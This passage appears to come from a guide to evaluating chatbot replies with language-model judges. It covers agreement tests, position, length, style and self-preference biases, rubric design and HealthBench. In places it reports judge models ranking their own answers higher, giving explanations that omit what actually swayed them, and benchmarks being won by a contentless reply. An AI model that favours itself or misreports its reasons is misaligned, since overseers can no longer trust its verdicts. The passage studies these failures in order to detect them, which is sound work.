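Suppose three supervisors grade 100 replies for tact. Compared with the first supervisor, the judge is closer to the other two on 8 replies, further from them on 14, and equally close on 78. The judge therefore matches or beats the supervisor on 86% of replies, and the supervisor matches or beats the judge on 92%. With the allowance of 0.2 used for experts, the judge has to beat 72%, which it does (p = 0.002). With an allowance of 0.1, it has to beat 82%, and 100 replies are too few to show that it does (p = 0.2).

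The choice of allowance can decide whether a judge passes. Calderon and colleagues tried different values on ten datasets, and nearly every judge passed above 0.3 and failed below 0.05. Giving the judge the largest allowance when it replaces experts is also questionable, because although experts cost the most, their mistakes would often matter most too. The shop should set the allowance before it sees the results, based on how many additional errors it could tolerate.

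At the suggested values, at least one of six models from 2024 passed on each of nine of the ten datasets, in some cases only with examples in the prompt. None passed on MT-Bench, where GPT-4 had seemed to match people. Results also varied by criterion. In a dataset about chatbots that give emotional support to queer teenagers, every model passed on sensitivity, but every model failed on four of the other nine qualities. The models tended to do worse where grading took more emotional intelligence or a better grasp of context. This is a reason to test tact separately rather than assume that a judge of "quality" covers it.

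The test has a serious weakness when failures are rare. If three supervisors agree perfectly on 90 good replies and 10 bad ones, the judge that passes everything does at least as well as any supervisor on 90% of replies, and each supervisor does at least as well as the judge on all of them. With the allowance for experts, the judge has to beat only 80%, so it passes the test against all three supervisors (p < 0.001), despite a kappa of 0. Something similar happened with a set of news summaries. People had given 89% of them the top score for factual consistency, and the only model that passed the test was a small one that gave top scores about as often. Calderon and colleagues suggest giving rare verdicts more weight. The shop could also collect enough known failures to make up half of the test set.

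In *AltRA-Test*, Omar, Dror and colleagues (2026) describe a newer test that avoids much of this problem. They draw three human verdicts on each reply and measure agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, then replace one of the three with the judge's verdict and measure again. They repeat this on many random samples of the replies and pass the judge if they can be 95% confident that it raises disagreement by less than a tenth. If the supervisors' alpha is 0.6, their disagreement is 0.4, so the mixed group's alpha has to stay above 0.56. If the supervisors agree perfectly, no added disagreement is allowed, so the judge that passes everything fails.

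The newer test also lets different people grade different replies, which helps if supervisors work different shifts, but each reply still needs at least three verdicts. In simulations where Omar and colleagues knew whether the judge was better than the people, their test was correct more often than the older one. They applied it to 18 judges on 20 datasets, and 71 of 201 combinations passed (35%). When they picked the best of five prompting methods for each judge, 95 passed (47%). A shop that tries several prompts should test the best one again on new replies, because its result is partly luck.

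Both tests check whether the judge is as good as one more human grader, so a judge can pass because the graders are poor. Omar and colleagues advise using their test only when human agreement is at least 0.2, which is a low threshold. The returns shop has a more basic problem because it has only two supervisors. It could train a third person to grade. Or it could use a version of the older test that treats one expert's verdicts as correct, and check whether the judge or a newly hired customer service agent agrees with her more. This comparison will be too easy for the judge if the new agent is careless.

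### Choosing which replies people should grade

All these checks need human verdicts. People usually grade a random sample of replies, but a small one can be unrepresentative. In *Metric Match*, Unell, Boneh and colleagues (2026) use other language models to choose a more representative sample. They have the judge and several other models score all the replies, and measure how well the judge agrees with those models overall. They then draw 20 random samples, and people grade only the one in which that agreement is closest to the overall figure.

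Across 15 datasets, this method reduced the average error in the estimated agreement by 18.7% compared with a random sample, or gave the same accuracy with 32.5% fewer human verdicts. It assumes that the judge disagrees with other models in much the same way as it disagrees with people. It was less effective for deciding whether the judge meets a set threshold, which is the decision a shop faces, and beat random sampling in about 65% of those comparisons. For a shop whose supervisors can grade 100 replies in an afternoon, the saving may not be worth the extra work, but it could be for a hospital that pays specialists by the hour.

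## Position, length, style and self-preference bias

The fourth premise of the case for using a judge is that its errors do not favour one of the systems being compared. This premise can be false even when the judge agrees with the supervisors on most replies, if its remaining errors tend to favour one system.

A judge that makes fewer mistakes can still pick the wrong version if its mistakes all favour one side. Suppose the shop compares an old and a new version of its returns bot on 1,000 customer messages, and the old version's reply is better in 600 cases. One judge picks the wrong reply in a random 20% of comparisons. It gives the old version 480 of those 600 and 80 of the other 400, or 560 wins in all. The old version's lead looks smaller than it is, but it still wins. A second judge picks the wrong reply in only 12% of comparisons, but every mistake favours the new version, which writes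 longer replies. The old version then gets 480 wins and the new one 520, so the worse version comes out ahead.

A judge may favour a reply for its position, its length, its formatting or the model that wrote it, and researchers have studied these four biases closely.

### Position

Position bias is a judge's tendency to favour a reply because of where it appears. It can affect any judge that compares two replies, but not one that grades a single reply at a time. Developers test for it by showing the judge each pair twice, with the order swapped the second time. If the judge picks the same reply both times, the order didn't affect the verdict, but if it picks whichever reply comes first, the order decided it.

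The test gives two figures. The flip rate is the share of pairs on which the verdict changes with the order. The position bias score measures how unevenly wins fall between the first and second positions. Each reply appears once in each position, so an unbiased judge should split them equally. In their audit of 21 judges, Norman and colleagues found scores on MT-Bench from 0.002 for Gemini 2.5 Pro to 0.192 for Qwen 3 8B. Some of the judges also went through the repeatability test:

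| Judge | Flip rate | Position bias | Repeatability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 8B | 18.9% | 0.192 | 0.992 |
| Minimax M2.7 | 18.1% | 0.020 | 0.888 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 12.2% | 0.125 | 0.988 |
| GPT-5.4 | 11.4% | 0.083 | 0.932 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 3.8% | 0.004 | 0.958 |

Qwen 3 8B and Minimax M2.7 changed their verdicts about equally often. Nearly all of Qwen's changes favoured the same position, which is position bias, while Minimax's were random errors that went in both directions and nearly cancelled out.

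Norman and colleagues define the score as the distance from a 50% share, so 0.192 would mean that one position won 69% of the time. But ignoring ties, a judge that changes its choice on 19% of pairs can move that share at most 9.5 points from 50%. The published scores fit the flip rates if they are instead the gap between the two positions' shares, which would make Qwen's split about 60 to 40. The judges rank in the same order under either definition.

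A repeatability test compares a judge's verdicts on the same pair of replies in the same order. A judge that always picks the first reply would get a perfect score, so the test could not have revealed Qwen's bias.

Position bias used to be worse. Earlier studies cited by Norman and colleagues found flip rates of 25% to 50%, while the median in their own audit was 9% on MT-Bench and 17% on the harder JudgeBench. But newer models are not always better. GPT-5.4 had a higher bias score than GPT-4o (0.083 against 0.045), and Gemini 2.5 Flash scored far higher than Gemini 2.5 Pro. Flip rates also depend on the difficulty of the comparisons. Llama 3.3 70B changed its verdict on 8% of pairs on MT-Bench and 25% on JudgeBench, so a shop should run the test on its own replies.

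A test for position bias can miss it if the two replies are identical. In *Judging the Judges*, Soumik (2026) put the same reply in both positions and found almost no preference for either (0.04 at most) in five judges, including Gemini 2.5 Flash, which scored 0.125 in the audit. A judge can recognise identical replies and call a tie, but it may still favour one position when two different replies are close in quality.

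### What swapping the order can and cannot fix

The usual remedy for position bias is to have the model judge each pair in both orders, keep the verdict if it is the same both times, and record a tie if it isn't. This doubles the number of calls. Soumik tested it on 400 MT-Bench comparisons with human votes and on 200 items from LLMBar, a set of adversarial pairs in which one reply is clearly better and the other is superficially appealing. The table gives agreement with the correct labels.

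| Judge | MT-Bench, one order | MT-Bench, both orders | LLMBar, one order | LLMBar, both orders |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 66.0% | 66.7% | 83.5% | 76.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 58.0% | 58.8% | 74.0% | 70.0% |
| GPT-4o | 65.0% | 66.5% | 73.4% | 62.3% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 65.0% | 68.0% | 66.5% | 60.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 63.5% | 68.2% | 80.0% | 78.5% |

Swapping the order of the answers helped a little on MT-Bench, though only Gemini 2.5 Flash's gain was statistically significant. On LLMBar it lowered every judge's score, and the losses for Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4o and Llama remained significant after correcting for multiple tests.

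Ties explain most of this. People had called 24% of the MT-Bench comparisons ties, so additional ties from the judge were often correct, but on LLMBar a tie is always wrong. A judge whose choice depends on the order of the replies will be right about half the time if it sees one order at random. If it sees both orders and its conflicting verdicts are counted as a tie, it scores nothing. Its score falls because it no longer gets credit for lucky guesses, even though it can tell the replies apart as well as before.

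When the shop compares two versions of its bot, it can avoid the penalty by counting a split verdict as half a win for each version. This cancels the position bias without discarding any comparisons. If the shop needs a decision on one particular pair, a split verdict is a good reason to ask a supervisor. It is cheaper to show each pair only once, in random order, but the bias then becomes random error, and the shop needs more comparisons to get the same precision. The shop should not always show the new version first, because if the grader favours the first reply 60 to 40, the new version would win 60% of comparisons against an equally good old one.

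### Length

Length bias is a judge's tendency to favour longer replies of equal quality. It could distort rankings on AlpacaEval, a 2023 benchmark in which a judge based on GPT-4 Turbo compared each model's replies to 805 instructions with those of a baseline model, also GPT-4 Turbo. The baseline scores 50% against itself by definition. Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues (2024), in *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval*, found that this same model's win rate fell to 22.9% when they told it to be as concise as possible and rose to 64.3% when they asked for as much detail as possible.

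Their correction estimates what the win rate would have been if both models had written replies of the same length. It starts with a logistic regression, a standard method for predicting a yes-or-no outcome:

P(m beats b) = logistic[(θ_m − θ_b) + φ × tanh(d / s) + (ψ_m − ψ_b) × γ_x]

Here m is the model under test and b the baseline. The logistic function, 1 / (1 + e^(−z)), turns any number z into a probability. The formula adds up three influences on the verdict:

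- θ_m − θ_b is the general difference between the two models.
- φ × tanh(d / s) is the effect of length. The difference in length between the two replies is d, and s is the standard deviation of such differences. The tanh function flattens out, so another 100 words matter less when the gap is already large. The fitted number φ measures how strongly the verdicts follow length.
- (ψ_m − ψ_b) × γ_x allows for some instructions being harder for the baseline than others.

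To remove the length effect, developers fit the formula to the judge's verdicts, then set d to zero and recalculate the probabilities. The middle term disappears because tanh(0) is 0. The average of the new probabilities is the length-controlled win rate.

Suppose the returns bot's new version writes replies one standard deviation longer than the old version's. The fitted model term is −0.2, φ is 1, and the difficulty term is zero. The length term is then 0.76, and the judge prefers the new version with a probability of logistic(−0.2 + 0.76), or 64%. Without the length term, the probability is logistic(−0.2), or 45%, and the old version is ahead.

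The correction removed most of the effect of the instructions about length, though not all of it:

| | Told to be concise | No instruction | Told to be detailed |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo, raw win rate | 22.9% | 50.0% | 64.3% |
| GPT-4 Turbo, length-controlled | 41.9% | 50.0% | 51.6% |
| Claude 2.1, raw win rate | 9.2% | 15.7% | 24.4% |
| Claude 2.1, length-controlled | 18.2% | 25.3% | 30.3% |

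The rank correlation with Chatbot Arena rose from 0.94 to 0.98 across 38 models, just short of statistical significance (p = 0.07). Arena's voters also like long replies, so the improvement suggests that the judge rewarded length more than people did, but it doesn't show that the corrected ranking is free of length bias. *Following Length Constraints in Instructions* (2024) found that developers could still move one model's corrected win rate between 23% and 29% by changing the length they asked for.

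The regression also can't separate the effect of extra length on the judge's decision from the effect of the extra content. If the new bot writes more because it explains how to post the lamp back, correcting for length may remove some of its real advantage.

### Two findings about length that seem to conflict

By 2026, length bias had either almost vanished or remained strong in some judges, depending on the test. Norman and colleagues measured the correlation between the difference in length and the verdict on MT-Bench, and it was below 0.011 for all 21 judges. Soumik had a model expand short answers, from 64 words to 178 on average, without adding new facts. The score is the share of pairs in which the judge preferred the longer reply minus the share in which it preferred the shorter one. The same five judges appear in both studies:

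| Judge | Correlation with length, natural pairs | Preference for the longer reply, controlled pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.0011 | +0.44 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.0025 | +0.40 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.0009 | +0.24 |
| GPT-4o | 0.0031 | −0.04 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.0035 | −0.12 |

Natural pairs are replies that models wrote in the ordinary way. Because they differ in quality as well as length, they show only whether longer replies tended to win in that set. Controlled pairs differ, as far as possible, only in length, so they show whether the additional words themselves change the verdict.

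A correlation near zero on natural pairs can therefore hide a bias. Suppose the shorter reply is better in 60 of 100 pairs because the longer ones ramble. A fair judge would pick the longer reply 40 times. A biased judge that also picks it in 10 of the other 60 pairs would choose it 50 times, which looks neutral. To find the bias on natural pairs, the shop has to check whether the judge picks the longer reply more often than the shop's supervisors do.

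The audit's correlations are also surprisingly small. In a sample of 2,391 pairs, even unrelated quantities typically have a correlation of around 0.02, positive or negative, by chance. The correlations for all 21 judges were closer to zero than that, so something in the calculation may be shrinking them. Norman and colleagues used one rubric and warn against concluding that the bias has gone.

The controlled test used only 50 pairs, so each score could be off by about 0.25 either way. The evidence of bias is still clear for Llama and Gemini 2.5 Pro, but the negative scores for GPT-4o and Claude could be due to chance. In 16 of the pairs, the answer meant to be expanded came out shorter than the original. Soumik kept these pairs and counted whichever reply was actually longer as the long one. On 25 further pairs, where the short version was a long answer cut to about 40% of its length, every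 judge chose the complete answer at least 88% of the time, so even judges that favour padding can recognise a complete answer.

More recent models still give longer answers better marks. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial*, Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues (2026) had eight current models answer 620 medical questions from practising US physicians and rank one another's answers. Answers twice as long ranked 1.31 places higher out of eight, after controlling for which model wrote them. Some of that may be deserved, because a longer medical answer can be more complete. But Ansari and colleagues also cite an experiment in which long answers kept their high scores even when paired with unrelated questions. Researchers have even used a fixed reply with no content to win benchmarks graded by a language model.

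For the returns bot, the 150-word limit already leaves less room for padding. The shop can test its judge by adding polite filler to 50 good replies and asking the judge to compare each padded reply with its original, in both orders. If the padded replies win noticeably more often than they lose, the shop should use the length-controlled win rate or compare replies of similar length. Telling the judge to reason step by step is not a safe fix. In Soumik's tests, it moved GPT-4o's score from −0.04 to +0.26, and none of the strategies reduced the bias in every judge.

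### Style

Style bias means preferring a reply for its presentation, such as headings, bold text and lists, when the content is the same. The evidence from 2023 and 2024 concerned people as much as judges. Arena, for example, found formatting effects among its voters. Soumik isolated the effect by writing 50 answers both with formatting and as plain prose. Each judge saw every pair in both orders. The score is again the difference between two shares, so +1 means the judge always chose the formatted version.

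| Judge | All topics | Factual questions | Creative writing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | +0.76 | +0.90 | +0.25 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | +0.72 | +0.80 | +0.40 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | +0.68 | +1.00 | 0.00 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | +0.40 | +0.70 | +0.10 |
| GPT-4o | +0.10 | +0.40 | −0.45 |

For four of the five judges, this effect was far larger than that of position, and only Llama had a stronger preference for length than for formatting.

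A preference for formatting isn't necessarily a mistake, since a list of steps can be easier to follow than a paragraph. Soumik and one volunteer therefore judged 30 of the pairs and chose the formatted version 57% of the time. On the same pairs, GPT-4o chose it 53% of the time, and the other four model judges chose it between 73% and 97% of the time. This is weak evidence about people in general, because there were only two human judges, one was the researcher, and they agreed on just 53% of the pairs. It does suggest that the choice is close to a matter of taste for human readers, while some model judges almost always choose the formatted version.

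If layout isn't one of its criteria, the shop can remove most of this bias by using a program to strip the formatting from both versions' replies before the judge sees them. If layout does matter, the shop should grade it separately, as the customer sees it. A judge may rate a reply full of asterisks as well organised even though it looks messy in a chat window that doesn't display bold text. Asking for step-by-step reasoning helped less, lowering Claude's bias score from 0.68 to 0.49 and Gemini 2.5 Pro's from 0.76 to 0.60.

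### Self-preference

Self-preference is a judge's tendency to favour replies that it or its own model family wrote. It is the hardest of the four biases to measure, because a good model's own replies may really be better. Early studies often compared the scores a judge gave its own replies with those it gave other models' replies. *Beyond the Surface* (2025) points out that this comparison mixes bias with real differences in quality, and instead compares the judge's scores with independent verdicts on the same replies.

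Dubois and colleagues measured self-preference bias in a small test in 2024. Mistral Large gave itself a win rate of 45.5% against GPT-4 Turbo, while a GPT-4 judge gave it 32.7% and Claude 3 Opus gave it 28.2%. All three judges ranked the five models tested in the same order, so the bias was smaller than the differences between the models.

A judge can also appear to prefer its own answers when a question is hard. If the judge answered the question wrongly, it probably found it difficult, so it may choose between two answers almost at random and often pick its own. Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, controlled for this by replacing the judge's wrong answer with another model's wrong answer to the same question. If the judge picks the other model's answer as often as it picked its own, its choices reflect difficulty rather than self-preference.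 Across 37,448 comparisons, only 10.4% of the self-preference measured by the older method remained after this control.

Individual models differed widely from the average. On multiple-choice questions, Llama 3.3 70B gave its own wrong answers 65% of its vote, 23 points more than it gave other models' wrong answers. The much smaller Llama 3.2 3B gave its own wrong answers 13 points less than it gave other models'. Larger models tended to keep more of the bias. Most of the models in the study are now old, and for open-ended tasks, other language models judged which answers were correct.

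The best recent measurement is the one by Ansari and colleagues. Each of the eight models ranked all eight answers to every question, without names and in random order. For each answer, the researchers took the average place that the other seven judges gave it and subtracted the place that its own model gave it. The answer is the same in both cases, so its quality cancels out. In this table, the places in the first two columns follow from the published win rates and differences:

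| Model | Place from the other judges | Place from itself | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 4.7 | 1.7 | 2.94 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 3.7 | 1.4 | 2.22 |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 4.1 | 2.8 | 1.24 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 2.0 | 1.0 | 0.97 |
| Qwen 3.5 122B | 6.6 | 5.9 | 0.73 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 4.7 | 4.0 | 0.68 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 4.5 | 3.8 | 0.65 |
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 7.0 | 6.7 | 0.32 |

Every model ranked its own answers higher than the other judges did, by 1.22 places on average. But the size of this gap isn't a fair way to compare the judges' bias. The other judges already put Claude Opus 5 second on average, so it could raise itself by only about one place, and it raised itself by nearly that much. The Qwen models may look more biased than they are, because a judge that ranks partly at random moves every answer towards the middle of the list, which helps weak answers whoever wrote them.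 Neither effect explains the result for GPT-5.6 Sol, which ranked itself near the top while the other judges placed it in the middle.

The bias also appeared in simulated conversations between doctors and patients, where it was 0.53 to 0.62 ranking places and did not clearly change as the conversations grew from two turns to eight. Ansari and colleagues have not finished their check by physicians, so it is not yet known which judges were closer to expert opinion. A model might rank its own answer higher because the answer has a strength that the other models' rankings did not reflect, but this seems unlikely to be true of all eight models.

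Hiding the models' names doesn't remove self-preference bias. On 200 of the questions, the average bias was 1.24 places without names and 1.15 with them. The judges seem to respond to something in the answers, perhaps a familiar style or way of reasoning. Tech Times' *When AI Grades AI* (2026) reports on a study of 20 models in which greater capability did not reduce self-preference and sometimes increased it.

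If both versions of the shop's bot run on the same model and differ only in their instructions, self-preference should largely cancel out. If one version runs on GPT-5.6 Sol and the other on Claude Opus 5, neither company's models should be the judge. A third company's model is safer but may not be neutral, since The Decoder reports that judges tend to favour models that make errors similar to their own.

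### Unknown biases and a test that covers them all

These four biases are the ones researchers thought to look for. *BIASSCOPE* (Lai, Ou and colleagues, 2026) automated the search. A strong model rewrites wrong answers to add a feature, such as an air of novelty, and the program checks whether the judge now picks them more often. It also looks in the judge's explanations of its mistakes for new features to test. Starting from seven known biases, it found between 14 and 48 more in each of seven small open models. Within one family, the number fell from 48 to 19 as the models grew from 1.5 to 14 billion parameters. These counts are probably too high, because any rise in the error rate, however small, counted as a bias. Still, the features raised the judges' error rates on JudgeBench by an average of 6.9 points.

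Garg (2026), in *Does a model's character affect how it judges other models?*, found that models trained to have different characters gave different scores to identical stories, although they favoured their own character only slightly. A shop could not expect to anticipate every influence this subtle.

It can instead test the premise directly. Supervisors compare the two versions' replies to, say, 200 customer messages without knowing which version wrote which, and the judge compares the same pairs. Suppose there are no ties, the supervisors prefer the new version in 90 pairs, the judge prefers it in 116, and they disagree on 40. If the judge's errors were random, it would prefer each version in about half of those 40 pairs. Instead, it prefers the new version in 33 and the old one in 7. Chance would produce a split this uneven less than once in a thousand tests.

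This result doesn't identify the cause, but the 33 pairs can help. If the new version's reply is longer in 30 of them, length is the first possible cause to check, and the padded replies will show whether it is responsible. The shop needs to repeat the comparison whenever it changes the model behind the bot, because a judge that treated the last two versions equally may still favour the next one.

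## How the rubric, the judge model and panels change the verdicts

The bot's scores can change even if the bot doesn't, because they also depend on the rubric, the material the judge sees, the judge model and the rule for combining several verdicts. If the shop measures a judge's agreement with the shop's supervisors and then rewrites the rubric or switches to a newer judge model, the old figure no longer applies.

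### Replacing a vague score with separate questions

Suppose the shop's first rubric is "Rate the helpfulness of the reply from 1 to 10." A judge might give the bot's reply about the cracked lamp a 7 because it apologised, gave a deadline and reported a refund. Another judge might notice that the deadline is wrong and give it a 4, but the shop couldn't tell from either score what to fix.

A better rubric leaves the length and the refund to programs and has the judge answer one question at a time:

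| Question for the judge | Lamp reply | What the change is meant to fix |
|---|---|---|
| Does the reply answer everything the customer asked? | Pass | "Helpful" has no fixed meaning, but any grader can list her questions and look for the answers |
| Does the attached policy support every claim about returns? | Fail | A polite tone can no longer make up for a false claim, and the judge doesn't have to guess the policy |
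| If she complained about the service, does the reply acknowledge it? | Fail | The judge no longer has to guess what the shop means by tact |
| Does the reply avoid asking for anything she has already said? | Pass | The judge has to look at the earlier turns |

The third question covers only part of tact, since even a sarcastic reply could acknowledge the complaint. The supervisors should add a question whenever they find a tactless reply that passes. The judge also needs a "does not apply" answer for replies to customers who haven't complained, because counting those replies as passes would inflate the score.

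The shop then has to decide how to combine the answers. An average would give the lamp reply 50%, although a wrong deadline can make a customer miss her refund. The shop could instead fail any reply that makes an unsupported claim and report the other questions separately.

Lagonsin (2026) reports in *Google warns LLM judges are biased & unreliable* that Google also recommends one criterion per evaluator. This is meant to limit the halo effect, in which polished writing raises a reply's score on unrelated criteria.

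### HealthBench and its physician-written rubrics

HealthBench, which OpenAI released in 2025, has a separate rubric for each of its 5,000 health conversations. OpenAI developed it with 262 physicians from 60 countries, and it contains 48,562 criteria, according to Fierce Healthcare's *OpenAI pushes further into healthcare with release of HealthBench*. Each criterion is worth points, and criteria that describe faults have negative points. The judge sees the whole conversation and one criterion at a time, and decides whether the reply meets it. The score is the sum of the points for the criteria met, divided by the total positive points available.

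Inspect Evals' *HealthBench*, the documentation for a public version of the test, gives the example of a woman with diabetes who is about to start insulin and is scared of needles:

| Criterion | Points |
|---|---|
| Explains why she needs insulin | 5 |
| Explains how to monitor her safety | 7 |
| Addresses her fear of needles | 6 |
| Recommends consulting a professional about the dose | 4 |
| Invents clinical information | −8 |
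| Gives an overly technical explanation | −2 |

A reply that meets the first four criteria and has neither fault scores 22/22. One that doesn't address her fear and includes an invented fact scores (5 + 7 + 4 − 8)/22, or 36%. The physicians can use points to penalize an invented fact more than an omission, but a reply's strengths can still outweigh the penalty. A reply that covers all four topics but includes an invented fact scores 64%, while an accurate reply that covers only the first two scores 55%.

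OpenAI tested the judge by comparing its verdicts with those of physicians. In *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench*, Borgohain and Mariathas (2026) analysed the 60,896 verdicts that 186 physicians gave on 29,511 cases. Each case pairs one reply with one of 34 criteria. Usually two physicians graded each case, and physicians disagreed on 22.5% of cases.

OpenAI measured agreement with macro F1. For one verdict, such as "met", F1 is

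F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall).

Precision here is the share of the judge's "met" verdicts that match the physicians', and recall is the share of the physicians' "met" verdicts that the judge also gives. Macro F1 is the average of the F1 for "met" and the F1 for "not met". Physicians chose "met" 77% of the time, so a judge that always chose "met" would match 77% of their verdicts but have a macro F1 of 0.44.

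GPT-4.1, the original judge, scored 0.709 for agreement with physicians. *MeditronFO* (2026) measured a newer open model, Gemma-4-31B, at 0.698. It also compared each physician with the others, and they scored 0.672. These judges therefore agree with physicians about as well as physicians agree among themselves, though this may not hold for every part of the data. On 52 cases examined in *JHealthBench-L* (2026), which adapts HealthBench for Japan, judges scored at most 0.674 and the physicians 0.728.

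Rewording the criteria would probably not remove most of the physicians' disagreement. Borgohain and Mariathas found that the choice of criterion explained only 3.6% to 6.9% of the variation in whether physicians disagreed. Missing context or an ambiguous question multiplied the odds of disagreement by 2.55, while real medical uncertainty had no measurable effect. These problems explained only about 3% of the variation, but a test's designers can fix them. The returns shop, for example, can give its graders the delivery date.

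### Later versions and bundled criteria

OpenAI has since released two related tests. HealthBench Professional, from April 2026, has 525 conversations about clinical work. The Decoder's *OpenAI says its new ChatGPT for Clinicians outperforms doctors on clinical tasks* reports that GPT-5.4 scored 59.0 on it when running in OpenAI's product for clinicians, while physicians' replies scored 43.7. OpenAI's *Introducing MentalHealthBench* (2026) describes a test with 1,215 conversations in eleven languages, developed with more than 80 licensed mental health experts.

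Small choices in such rubrics can change the scores. Dixit and Hosseini (2026), in *Are We Grading Properly?*, looked at criteria that bundle several requirements. If a 6-point criterion requires "at least one of" three things, a reply with only one of them earns 6 points. If it requires "all of" them, the same reply earns nothing. If the criterion is split into three worth 2 points each, the reply earns 2 points.

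Dixit and Hosseini split the bundles in HealthBench Professional and had the same judge grade the same replies again. Scores fell by 8 to 16 points, depending on the judge and the replies, in conversations with an "at least one of" bundle, and rose by 18.9 points in those with an "all of" bundle. The two effects partly cancelled out over the whole test. Scores for six models fell by 0.6 to 2.9 points, and their ranking stayed the same.

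Splitting a criterion isn't always right, because the physician may have meant "at least one of". If the returns shop requires the deadline, the address and the packing instructions, it has to decide whether an answer with only two of them is useful to the customer.

The study also suggests that judges agree more on concrete questions. When five models judged which criteria were badly written, their average kappa was between 0.08 and 0.30, depending on the type of flaw, so the verdicts depended heavily on the choice of judge. Their average kappa was between 0.74 and 0.88 when they judged whether a reply met a given criterion, though agreement between judges doesn't prove that they are right.

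### A question written for each test case

Sirdeshmukh, Deshpande and colleagues (2025), in *MultiChallenge*, went a step further and wrote a separate yes or no question for each of 273 test conversations. In one, a user asks for a restaurant and mentions that his girlfriend has a nut allergy. Later he asks for dessert recipes to make for her. The question for the judge is whether any of the recipes contains nuts, so the judge needs only the final reply to answer it. (The paper describes "yes" as the passing answer, but here it is "no", so a test should record which answer counts as a pass.)

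With these questions, the judge agreed with experienced human raters on 94% of replies. When it received the whole conversation and general pass/fail criteria, it agreed on only about 37%.

The judge agreed with human raters only 37% of the time in the second case. Failing every reply would have given about 77% agreement, because the raters passed only about 23% of the replies. The judge must therefore have passed more than half of the replies that the raters failed. Sirdeshmukh and colleagues suggest that it couldn't recognise failures on tasks that it usually failed itself. With the written question, the judge no longer has to notice that the allergy matters, which is the hard part.

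The experiment changed both the question and the material the judge saw, so it doesn't show how much each contributed. The researchers also left out cases where current models couldn't answer the question, which favours the new method. The work is also slow, since a trained person took 74 minutes on average to edit a computer-generated draft into a finished test case. At that rate, 273 cases would take about 335 hours.

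### One reply or the whole conversation

The returns shop can write such questions for its test conversations. If the right deadline is June 30, the judge can answer "Does the reply say that she can return the lamp until June 30?" from the reply alone. For live conversations nobody has written the question, so the judge has to find the relevant facts itself.

The judge needs the policy, the reply and the facts of the order to decide whether the policy supports a claim. It also needs the earlier turns to grade tact or memory. When the judge is given the whole conversation, the rubric should state which reply to grade. Otherwise the judge may fail a good final reply because of a mistake in an earlier one.

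The shop can use its calibration set to test how much of the conversation the judge should see. It asks the judge the same question twice, once with the reply and the relevant facts and once with the whole conversation, and compares both sets of verdicts with the supervisors'.

### Rules in a long list

Giving the judge every criterion at once reduces the number of calls. Liao, Nadeem and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Judge Models to Be Logically Consistent Multi-Rule Interpreters*, tested how this affects the verdicts. They gave six judges 500 conversations and a simplified version of the 57 rules in OpenAI's Model Spec, which describes how the company wants its models to behave. Each judge checked every rule in a separate call and also checked the whole list in one call.

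In one conversation, a parent asks whether melatonin is safe for a 10-year-old. The reply calls it generally safe and suggests trying it for a few weeks. Claude Haiku 5.5 flagged the reply when given only the rule against giving regulated advice, but found no violation when given all 57 rules.

Liao and colleagues call a judge inconsistent on a conversation if its verdict on the whole list of rules differs from the one implied by its verdicts on the individual rules. Judges were inconsistent in roughly 10% to 30% of conversations with two rules, depending on the judge, and in 40% to 80% with all 57.

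Part of that increase could come from false alarms in the separate calls. If a judge wrongly flags 2% of good replies on each rule, and these errors are independent, two calls will flag about 4% of good replies, but 57 calls will flag 68%. (MagicSchool, an education technology company, has also found that long checklists cause false alarms.)

The other main result compares verdicts on one rule at a time, so false alarms that add up over many calls can't explain it. For 65% to 79% of the rules, depending on the judge, the share of conversations flagged differed significantly between checking the rule alone and checking it as part of the list. The judge was almost always more lenient when the rule was in the list. Within a call, the verdict on the whole list nearly always followed from the verdicts on its rules, so the judges could combine verdicts correctly but applied the individual rules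 differently in the two settings. The experiment had no correct labels, so it doesn't show whether the stricter or the more lenient verdicts were right.

Requiring a written verdict on every rule before the overall one made three judges more consistent and two less consistent. Two other remedies worked better:

- **Training.** Liao and colleagues trained Gemma-4-31B to bring its verdict on the list into line with its separate verdicts. Inconsistency fell from 71% to 38% of conversations that were not used in training.
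- **Clearer rules.** An automated process rewrote the list, adding exceptions and stating which rules take priority. The two best rewrites fixed the inconsistency in 18% and 21% of conversations and introduced it in 4%.

The shop has few enough criteria to grade each one in a separate call, as Anthropic advises. It should still write down how the criteria interact. For example, a customer who has had to write three times should get an apology, even if the reply is otherwise very short.

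### Whether to trust the judge's reasons

A judge usually explains its verdict, and a sensible explanation makes the verdict easier to believe. *The Judge Who Never Admits* (Marioriyad, Asgari and colleagues, 2026) tested whether these explanations mention what influenced the verdict. Six models compared pairs of replies, each followed by an invented label such as "written recently (in 2025)" or "written a long time ago (in 1950)". The researchers swapped the labels and left the replies unchanged.

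The shift in this table, in percentage points, is how often the judge picked the first reply when that reply had the favoured label, minus how often it picked the first reply when the second had the label. The last column gives the share of explanations that mentioned the label.

| Judge | Task | Favoured label | Shift | Mentioned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | Factual questions | Recent | 30 | 0% |
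| Qwen3-235B | Factual questions | Recent | 32 | 57% |
| Claude 3 Haiku | Creative writing | Recent | 71 | 0% |
| Qwen3-235B | Creative writing | Educated author | 74 | 13% |

The explanations could also overstate a label's influence. On factual questions, the authors' supposed ethnicity came up in 46% of Qwen3-235B's explanations, although swapping those labels shifted its choices by only 3 points. Gender labels had little effect on any judge and came up in none of the explanations.

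All six models are old, and each task had only 100 pairs. The prompt also had the judges give their choice before their reason, so the written reason could not have guided the choice. A judge that reasons first might do better, but Marioriyad and colleagues did not test this.

The shop should therefore remove anything the judge doesn't need, such as a label identifying the new bot's reply. Explanations are still useful when they contain a claim somebody can check. If the judge writes that the policy counts 30 days from delivery, a supervisor can look it up. But she can't tell from the explanation whether the judge would have given the same verdict without the label.

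### Changing the judge model

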